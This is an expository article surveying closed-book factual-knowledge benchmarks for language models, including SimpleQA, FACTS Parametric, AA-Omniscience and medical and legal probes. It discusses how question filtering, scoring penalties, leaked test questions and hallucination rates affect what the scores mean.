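A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured this in two ways. First, they asked models for a best guess and a confidence percentage. Answers with higher confidence were more often correct, but all the models they tested were consistently overconfident.

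They also asked each question 100 times, with a setting that lets answers vary, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview the two were about equal, so an answer it gave 60 times out of 100 was right roughly 60% of the time. Answer frequency was therefore a better guide to what o1-preview knew than the percentages it stated. In both tests, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family.

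### What selection by failure does to a score

GPT-4o's score of 38% does not mean that it knew 38% of the facts that people might ask about. For example, if a model knows 900 of the 1,000 facts in a field and a test designer keeps only the 100 questions it gets wrong, the model would score 0% on that test despite knowing 90% of the facts.

| Model | Facts known, out of 1,000 | Score on the 100 test questions |
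|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 900 | 0% |
| Model B | 920 | 40% |
| Model C | 950 | 60% |
| Model D | 850 | 30% |

Models B and C store 92% and 95% of the facts in the field, but they score 40% and 60%. The test ranks them correctly and greatly exaggerates the difference between them, which helps developers tell two good models apart. But it badly underrates the filter model. Model D stores 50 fewer facts than the filter model and still scores higher, because some of D's facts happen to be ones the filter model lacks. Any other model that lacks the same facts, perhaps because it was trained on similar text, is also at a disadvantage.

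SimpleQA's filter was less strict than this, because a question qualified if just one of four attempts was wrong. If each attempt were independent and had a 90% chance of being right, about a third of the questions would still qualify. Versions of GPT-4 tend to miss the same questions, so the real share would be lower, but SimpleQA must contain some facts that GPT-4 usually got right. Wei and colleagues worried that the test was hard only for OpenAI's models, but they took Claude's low scores as a sign that it was hard for other companies' models too.

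Choosing questions because models failed them also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong official answer, and that a model correctly answers 800 of the other 980. The model is marked wrong on the remaining 180 and on the 20 faulty questions. If the designer keeps only these 200, the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 10%. OpenAI's second trainer would catch many of these, but not those where both trainers relied on the same mistaken claim.

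### What Google found wrong with SimpleQA

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong official answers, many near-duplicates and a lopsided choice of subjects among SimpleQA's questions. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and several about which episode of *South Park* contains a particular scene. A third of all the answers were dates. Haas and colleagues think the trainers' incentives were probably to blame. A trainer who had found a kind of question that models failed could easily write more like it.

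They cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages. The table gives the number of questions left after each stage and the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on them.

| Stage | Questions left | F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
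| Remove sources that restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous or disputed answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove disputed numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions for conflicting sources or ambiguity. That is 12% of the 1,218 they checked at that stage, four times the 3% that OpenAI had estimated. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because when choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, which favours questions with faulty reference answers. The true error rate in the original SimpleQA is probably between the two.

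Haas and colleagues removed many more questions for other reasons, including 809 because the websites that supported the answers restrict how AI companies may use their pages. An obscure fact may appear on only a few websites, so a developer that respects the restrictions might have no other source for it.

Haas and colleagues also fixed problems with the judge. They had it grade the same answers ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most. The old instructions required a number to match the official answer to the last significant figure. For example, 2,111,532 was marked wrong as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the official answer was 2,111,578. The new answer key gives an acceptable range for such quantities, but small counts must still be exact. Under the new instructions, the judge must also ignore extra information and treat a list of guesses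 as not attempted unless the model settles on one.

Removing disputed questions and accepting ranges made the test easier, but the last filter made it harder again, so the average score across 13 models hardly changed. Four models' scores did change significantly. OpenAI's o4-mini gained about three points, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about four each. The losses may come partly from the filter, because the three models used for it included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Sonnet 4.

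Haas and colleagues also report that models scored nearly perfectly when given tools such as web search, so SimpleQA Verified is useful only as a closed-book test.

### FACTS Parametric: questions that users care about

The trainers who wrote SimpleQA decided what to ask, and some of their questions are about facts most people will never need, such as when a particular Colombian municipality was founded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) presents a suite of four tests from Google. The closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, started instead from questions that reflect the interests of many users. It has 2,104 questions, many worded like web searches, such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "triphosgene boiling point (°C)".

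Popular questions tend to be easy, so Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent topics among those that enough users had shown interest in. Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted an answer to each question using a search tool, and the researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported its answer. Nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, so a model that misses one of these questions was probably trained on the fact but failed to store or recall it.

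Next, Cheng and colleagues gave the questions to five open models without search and kept only the questions that all five missed. They used open models because they planned to test closed ones and did not want the filter to lower any closed model's score. An open model similar to the five would presumably score very low on the finished test, however much factual knowledge it stored. Finally, three people checked every question and its answer, and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer.

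Eight of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested also appear in the SimpleQA Verified results. The table shows accuracy, with the share of questions not attempted in brackets, both in percent.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 (1.1) | 63.2 (1.9) |
| o3 | 51.6 (0.7) | 57.0 (1.9) |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 (5.4) | 55.7 (13.3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 (0.7) | 51.5 (3.8) |
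| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 (3.1) | 30.6 (5.1) |
| o4-mini | 23.0 (3.5) | 20.4 (10.5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 (59.6) | 16.0 (67.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 (66.1) | 20.3 (45.1) |

The models rank in almost the same order on both tests, although the tests drew their questions from different sources and used different models to filter them. This is good evidence that tests of this kind rank models sensibly. The bottom two models are hard to place because they declined to answer about half the questions or more.

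Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on FACTS Parametric, with 76.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and graded the results, which might favor Google's models. Cheng and colleagues compared its grading with that of a panel of judges from three companies and got the same ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the original SimpleQA, which Google had no part in writing.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 got 43.2%, more than twelve points below GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.5%, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.1, although it declined to answer half as often. A newer model may be smaller than its predecessor, or its developer may have devoted more of its training to code and mathematics.

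### Why scores have risen

The top scores have risen quickly since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy on SimpleQA Verified of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The research group Epoch AI runs the same test itself. In December 2026, its page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed 74% for that model, which Google released in February, and 94% for the best model so far.

More guessing cannot explain that last jump. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the prompt used since August 27, 2026 states that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a best guess. Epoch AI withdrew all its earlier scores. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The new instruction cut the average share of questions declined by the retested models from 15% to under 1%. Older scores from other sources still depend on both knowledge and willingness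 to guess.

Even with the instruction, models' scores differ far more on this test than on many others. An Anthropic model from February 2026 scored 47% in Epoch AI's runs, 27 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April 2026, DeepSeek reported 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9% for its own V4 Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same four models scored within four points of each other.

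Some of the rise must be real knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on FACTS Parametric. The paper that reported this result also introduced the questions, so the model could not have learned them from the public web beforehand. But the questions came from Google, so this doesn't rule out that Google had trained the model on similar ones.

Leaked questions are a greater worry for SimpleQA, because OpenAI put the questions and answers online in 2024. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train on text from the public web, so any fixed test that is online can end up in the training data even if they try to exclude it. A model can then get a question right because it has memorized the test's answers. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. It could plausibly explain part of the 94% too, but a high score alone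 can't show that.

FACTS Parametric limits the problem by keeping half of its questions private. The published scores average the two halves, but separate scores would be more informative, since a model that did much better on the public half would probably have seen those questions. Bang and colleagues generate new questions from Wikipedia every time they run their test. This makes leaks unlikely, but they then have to show that scores stay stable from one run to the next.

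New questions could also show how much of the rise in SimpleQA scores comes from leaks, but only if their writers filtered them with the old GPT-4 versions used for SimpleQA. Questions filtered with a current model would be harder by design, so a lower score on them would not be evidence of leaks.

A developer can also tailor a model's training to a test without using the test's questions. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and models learn a rare fact much better when they see it many times. Repeating Wikipedia's more obscure pages often enough in training would therefore raise the score. The model would really know those facts, including many that SimpleQA doesn't test, but it might not know any more about subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

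Small models have improved as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports a score of 43.3% for that model, released in March 2026, while Haas and colleagues measured 10.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newer model may be larger, but Google doesn't publish the size of either. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily contradict *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which found that SimpleQA scores for open models of a given size have hardly changed.

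## AA-Omniscience: professional knowledge, with wrong answers penalized

Many of SimpleQA's questions are about awards, television episodes and founding dates. AA-Omniscience, released by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in November 2025, covers facts people need at work, such as which error a line of JavaScript produces or which court case addressed a point of contract law. It is also a closed-book test, but it subtracts a point for every wrong answer, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by guessing wildly.

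*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages, and people who work in them already use language models heavily.

Models at work can usually search the web, but they still need stored knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

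### An automated question writer

Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent built on GPT-5 to write AA-Omniscience's questions, whereas people wrote SimpleQA's. The agent takes a fact from official documentation or a recognized publication, in the latest edition where possible, and turns it into a question with one short answer. It then revises or deletes questions that are ambiguous or that depend on seeing the source.

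One draft question asked which error occurs in "the example of super.prop", which only someone with the page open could answer. The revised question names the JavaScript operation that causes the error. The agent deleted a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified, because that is a fact about the page, not about Python. Legal questions may still cite sections of a law, since lawyers have to know them.

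Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test hard. As with SimpleQA, a score therefore does not estimate how much of a field a model knows.

Generating the questions automatically makes it easy to add topics and newer facts. But GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all of them, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favor OpenAI's models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

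Artificial Analysis later corrected some questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point instead of gaining one. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew every fact would score 94 out of 100.

### Four grades and three measures

The model is told to give only the answer, and to admit that it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, rather than answer wrongly. An LLM judge then gives the reply one of four grades. For example, the official answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The judge grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as not attempted.

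The first judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5. Its instructions are somewhat inconsistent. They count "100.2 million" as correct for an official answer of 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct for an official answer of 28 million.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and let *N* be their total. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

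accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Partially correct answers neither gain nor lose points.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined, so it isn't the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Only 11% of its answers are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. If the model then learns the answers to five of the questions it declined, its hallucination rate rises to 67%, although it makes no more mistakes than before.

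Any two of the three measures determine the third. For example, accuracy minus the net score gives the share of wrong answers, and dividing that by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the hallucination rate.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Jackson and colleagues base their case for a penalty on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Most tests score only accuracy, so a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and over thousands of questions it will outscore a model with the same knowledge that leaves such questions unanswered.

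OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give it a score of −51, compared with −4 for the newer one.

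Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on the leading tests, so the models learn to guess. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining, while the tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit. They conclude that a few specialized tests that penalize wrong answers will change little while the main ones still reward guessing. The argument is plausible, but they support it with a proof and a review of scoring rules, not with an experiment showing that different scoring makes a model guess less.

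They also explain why pre-training produces wrong answers in the first place, even if every statement in the training text is true. They imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. A language model can do this task by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

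The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements it wrongly classifies as valid or erroneous. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the paper argues is small after pre-training.

If someone never appeared in the training text, the model has no pattern from which to learn their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It can tell correct dates from wrong ones hardly better than chance, so its misclassification rate is near one half and its error rate when it generates a date is near 100%.

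The researchers also derive a lower limit on the error rate from how often facts occur in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. This is another reason to expect errors in the long tail, though later training can still teach a model to decline to answer.

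### How large the penalty should be

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. Answering raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). AA-Omniscience sets λ to 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 would raise the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 would raise it to 90%.

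Kalai and colleagues recommend that the prompt state the confidence threshold for answering. AA-Omniscience's prompt says only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A model that declines whenever it is less than 90% confident follows that instruction, but it will score lower than an equally knowledgeable and well-calibrated model with a 50% threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the threshold is unstated, no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right.

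A model that declined every question would score zero. That would have placed it fourth when Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, because only three scored above zero. They acknowledge this as a limitation, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for each wrong answer, so that a model with half its answers right and half wrong would score 25 instead of zero.

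Whether a model that declines every question deserves to rank fourth depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With wrong answers penalized as much as right answers are rewarded, GPT-5 scored about −10, with 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher, at about −6, despite its 16% accuracy, because its hallucination rate was only 26%. GPT-5 would be more useful to someone who checks every answer.

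In law, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer may be too mild, because an invented citation can cost attorneys far more than an "I don't know" would. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI. In one, the court ordered the attorneys to pay more than $110,000.

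### Which models led in which domains

In November 2025, no model led in every domain. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These three were the only models with overall scores above zero. Among lower-ranked models, rank could vary more between domains. Grok 4 Fast, a lighter version of Grok 4, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

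Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field. This is sensible for whole domains, which average about 1,000 questions each, but a single topic averages only about 143. For a model with roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, the standard error of a topic's net score is then about seven points, which is more than Claude Opus 4.1's overall score of 4.8. A small lead in one topic may therefore depend on which questions were included in the test.

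The published charts also can't show whether models do better in one domain than another. Artificial Analysis colours each domain separately, from red for the lowest-scoring model to green for the highest. If scores ran from −60 to −10 in law and from −10 to 40 in health, the best model in each would be the same green. The charts for programming languages use the same method, so they show which model did best on Python or JavaScript, but not whether models did better on Python than on JavaScript.

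Publishing the unadjusted scores would help only partly, because the difficulty filter may have removed more easy questions from one domain than from another. A lower score in law could then mean only that the legal questions were harder.

### Larger models are more accurate but not always more reliable

Among open models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters. This agrees with *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which tested mostly obscure general facts rather than professional ones.

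The net score did not follow size as closely, because larger models were not consistently more likely to decline to answer. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored higher than larger versions of Kimi K2, mainly because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with nine billion parameters, also scored higher than some larger models.

Artificial Analysis (2026) used the link between size and accuracy to suggest that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. It said the lower accuracy of Claude Opus 5, released in July, was expected given the two models' size classes. Accuracy also depends on the training text, so these guesses have the same weakness as Bojie Li's size estimates.

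### From 39% to 79% in thirteen months

The table shows the most accurate model over time. Artificial Analysis published most of the figures, and the rest come from the formulas above. All are percentages except the net score.

| Date | Most accurate model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | just above 0 | 64 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 13 | 88 |
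| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 20 | 86 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 43 | 64 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 43 | 73 |
| December 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 57 |

The last row comes from version 1.1 of the test, which replaced the original in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025 and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones, and changed the judge to GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

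We therefore can't subtract 67 from 79 and say the best model gained 12 points in three months. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page, notes that most models score lower on the new version. If that is also true of Claude Fable 5.1, the real improvement was larger than 12 points.

Scores also changed within the first version. Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 at its launch in June, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives its hallucination rate as 55%. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 61%, four points below the 65% listed in August. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate was 50% in July, but its August scores imply a rate of about 62%.

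Differences of a few points between months may reflect a change in the grading model rather than in the models tested. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved grading checks in its overall index to a more capable model, though it's unclear whether this included AA-Omniscience.

The Claude Fable scores also include some answers from other models, because Anthropic's safety filters pass certain questions to an older model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. If Fable would have correctly answered some questions that Opus did not, its score understates its knowledge.

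Leaked questions seem to be a smaller problem for AA-Omniscience than for SimpleQA, because Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which shows that the two sets are about equally hard. But these scores date from the version's launch, before developers had much chance to train on the new public questions, so a later comparison would be a better check for leaks.

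### Knowing more and declining more often

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a model's net score can rise without any gain in accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the hallucination rate fell by 38 points, from 88% to 50%. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score of 33 implies about 55%. The newer model apparently answered no more questions correctly, but its net score was about 20 points higher because it declined many questions that the older one got wrong.

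Claude Fable 5.1 changed in the opposite way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it had a higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). The newer model therefore answered 23.8% of all questions incorrectly, and the older one 22.0%. Subtracting these percentages from the accuracies gives both models a net score of 43.4.

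The two leaders on version 1.1 differ even more in hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong answers. In total, 21% of its responses were not correct, so its hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or about 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, the lowest of any model on the live page.

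Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must be between 45% and about 66%. The lower limit comes from Voss, who describes its 4.2% hallucination rate as the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy. The upper limit comes from the live page, where versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon gives so few wrong answers that an accuracy above about 66% would put it in the top three.

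Out of 3,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 thus answered about 2,370 correctly and 360 wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered between 1,350 and 1,980 correctly and about 40 to 70 wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, but Gemini 4 Carbon would lead with a penalty of four points, even if it answered only 1,350 correctly. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

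Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, scores accuracy and wrong answers separately, which avoids choosing a penalty. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and the share of non-correct responses that are not wrong answers counts for 5%. In an earlier version, accuracy and hallucination rate counted for 6.25% each, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

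At high accuracy, this method can slightly lower a model's index score when the model learns a new fact. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question that it now declines, the gain in accuracy would add about 0.0033 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would also rise, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by fewer responses that aren't correct, and this would subtract about 0.0045 points. By contrast, another correct answer always raises the net score.

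A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. OpenAI suggests that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with a little has to assess whether it can answer each one.

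Gemini 4 Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it is not refusing them all, but it may still be declining some that it could have answered correctly. A tester could check by asking the declined questions again and insisting on a best guess, as Epoch AI now does with SimpleQA Verified. Many correct guesses would mean that the model has stored more facts than its accuracy on AA-Omniscience suggests, while few would mean that it had good reason to decline.

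## Medicine, law and history tested against specialist sources

AA-Omniscience has enough questions in each domain to rank models, but too few to show which parts of a field a model gets wrong. Medicine, law and history have large records in which specialists have already sorted facts by type, court or region. Researchers have turned several of these records into closed-book tests with thousands of questions, so they can sort a model's errors by the same categories.

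### Medicine: drugs, genes and symptoms

*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced BioLAMA, a medical version of LAMA with about 49,000 triples. The triples come from Wikidata, the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). CTD records how chemicals, genes and diseases affect one another, and UMLS links terms across more than 150 medical vocabularies. A typical question is "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___". The researchers removed questions that gave away the answer, such as one linking iron deficiency to iron.

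LAMA accepted only single-token answers, but medical names are long. BioLAMA's answers average 4.5 tokens, so the models had to fill several blanks, starting with the token they were most confident about. An answer counted as correct if it matched any answer listed in the database. Two of the models, BioBERT and Bio-LM, were trained on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical research. Sung and colleagues compared them with BEST, a program that searches PubMed for the answer. The table shows the percentage of top answers that were correct.

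| | CTD | UMLS | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hand-written prompts | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| BioBERT, hand-written prompts | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Bio-LM, hand-written prompts | 1.8 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Bio-LM, OptiPrompt | 3.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| BEST | 5.1 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Most common answer | 11.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

On CTD and UMLS, always giving the most common answer would have beaten every model. The best model did worst on CTD's facts, such as which protein a chemical activates, and best on Wikidata's, which include standard drug treatments. Accepting any of the top five answers raised its average accuracy from 7.3% to 18.5%.

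Much of this modest score probably came from the prompts alone. When Sung and colleagues hid the subject, as Cao and colleagues had done with LAMA, the language models' answers correlated at over 0.6 with their answers when the subject was included. Bio-LM ranked ESR1 first for each of four chemicals when asked which protein the chemical activates. When asked for the symptoms of four rare growths, its first answer was always headache or pain. Its answers about treatments did depend on the disease, however, and for influenza its first answer was zanamivir, a flu drug.

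In *Rewire-then-Probe*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a second test, MedLAMA, from UMLS alone. It has 1,000 questions for each of 19 relations, such as "Entecavir may prevent ___" (hepatitis B). With existing methods, a model's top ten answers included the right one for at most 3% of the questions.

Meng and colleagues suspected that the format was partly to blame, since only 2.6% of the answers are single tokens. They split 10,000 random PubMed sentences in half and trained the models for less than a minute to match the halves. Each model then ranked the names in the database by how well they matched the question. PubMedBERT, another model trained on PubMed, ranked the right answer in its top ten for 24% of the questions. The random sentences could hardly have taught it so many of the answers, so it must have stored most of that knowledge already. But ranking names only tests whether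 a model recognizes the answer.

The UMLS database was incomplete too. A cell biologist reviewed PubMedBERT's top ten answers to 15 questions. UMLS listed 13 of these 150 answers as correct, and the biologist judged another 20 to be fully correct. The sample is too small to adjust the scores, but it shows that a model can lose points for a correct answer that the database lacks.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in late 2025 on medical guidelines and legal cases, among other subjects. One medical question asks what authoritative guidelines say about protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment. The model must cite a source for every factual claim and then answer two follow-up questions from another model. An LLM judge takes up to five claims from each reply, looks up the sources and reads them in full where it can.

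A claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong or the source doesn't support it. The hallucination rate in the table is the percentage of checked claims that are hallucinated, so it differs from AA-Omniscience's measure of the same name.

| Model | Medical guidelines | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 74.0 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | 48.8 | 35.6 |
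| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9 | 46.0 |

A true claim with the wrong citation also fails, so these figures don't mean that three quarters or more of the medical claims were false. Fan and colleagues also tested a third subject, questions about research papers. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 got the citation wrong for 39% of its claims there, and for about another 45% it cited a real source that didn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that the titles of papers appear often online while the details appear only in the full text. If so, models probably also lack the details of medical guidelines more than their names.

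The judge also makes mistakes, agreeing with human reviewers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Newer models have replaced all those in the table.

### Law: articles, sections and court decisions

LegalLAMA, which Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2023, takes its sentences from court decisions and contracts. In one, a mother complains to the European Court of Human Rights that prison authorities failed to protect her son's right to life. The model has to fill in the number of the article she relied on, Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It ranks all the possible answers for the task and scores 1 if the right one comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives the average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100 for two of the eight tasks.

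| Model | Legal training text | Convention articles | Sections of Canada's Criminal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | None in particular | 41 | 20 |
| CaseLawBERT | US court decisions | 38 | 18 |
| LegalBERT | European, UK and US law | 91 | 22 |
| LexLM-large | Six legal systems, including Canada's | 94 | 69 |

A model did well on a legal system only if it had been trained on text from that system. Training on US decisions did not help with the European Convention, and LegalBERT, which had not been trained specifically on Canadian law, did only slightly better than a general model on the Criminal Code.

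A high score doesn't always require a stored fact, because the surrounding text can give strong hints. For example, "right to life" is close to the title of Article 2. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024) notes that models like BERT are also given one blank for each token, which reveals the length of the answer. When the hints were weak, even LexLM-large could fail badly. One passage described the first prosecution under a new New York law and gave little more than an article number and a date. The model filled in "sexual abuse" where the missing words were "computer crime".

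LegalLAMA tests knowledge of legal terms and section numbers. Lawyers also need facts about individual cases. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two other models of the time on such facts in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts, spread across years and locations, and asked questions such as who wrote the majority opinion. The correct answers came from court databases.

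The hallucination rate here is the share of all replies that contradict the record, and declining to answer does not count as one. It ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table shows GPT-4's rate on four questions, in percent.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
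| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45 | 50 | – |
| What is the citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |

Across all the questions, models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Part of this difference comes from the first question, which asks which court decided the case. Its prompt includes the citation, which reveals the level of the court. That is enough to identify the Supreme Court, but it leaves 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts to choose from. GPT-4 did little better than chance at saying whether the court affirmed or reversed.

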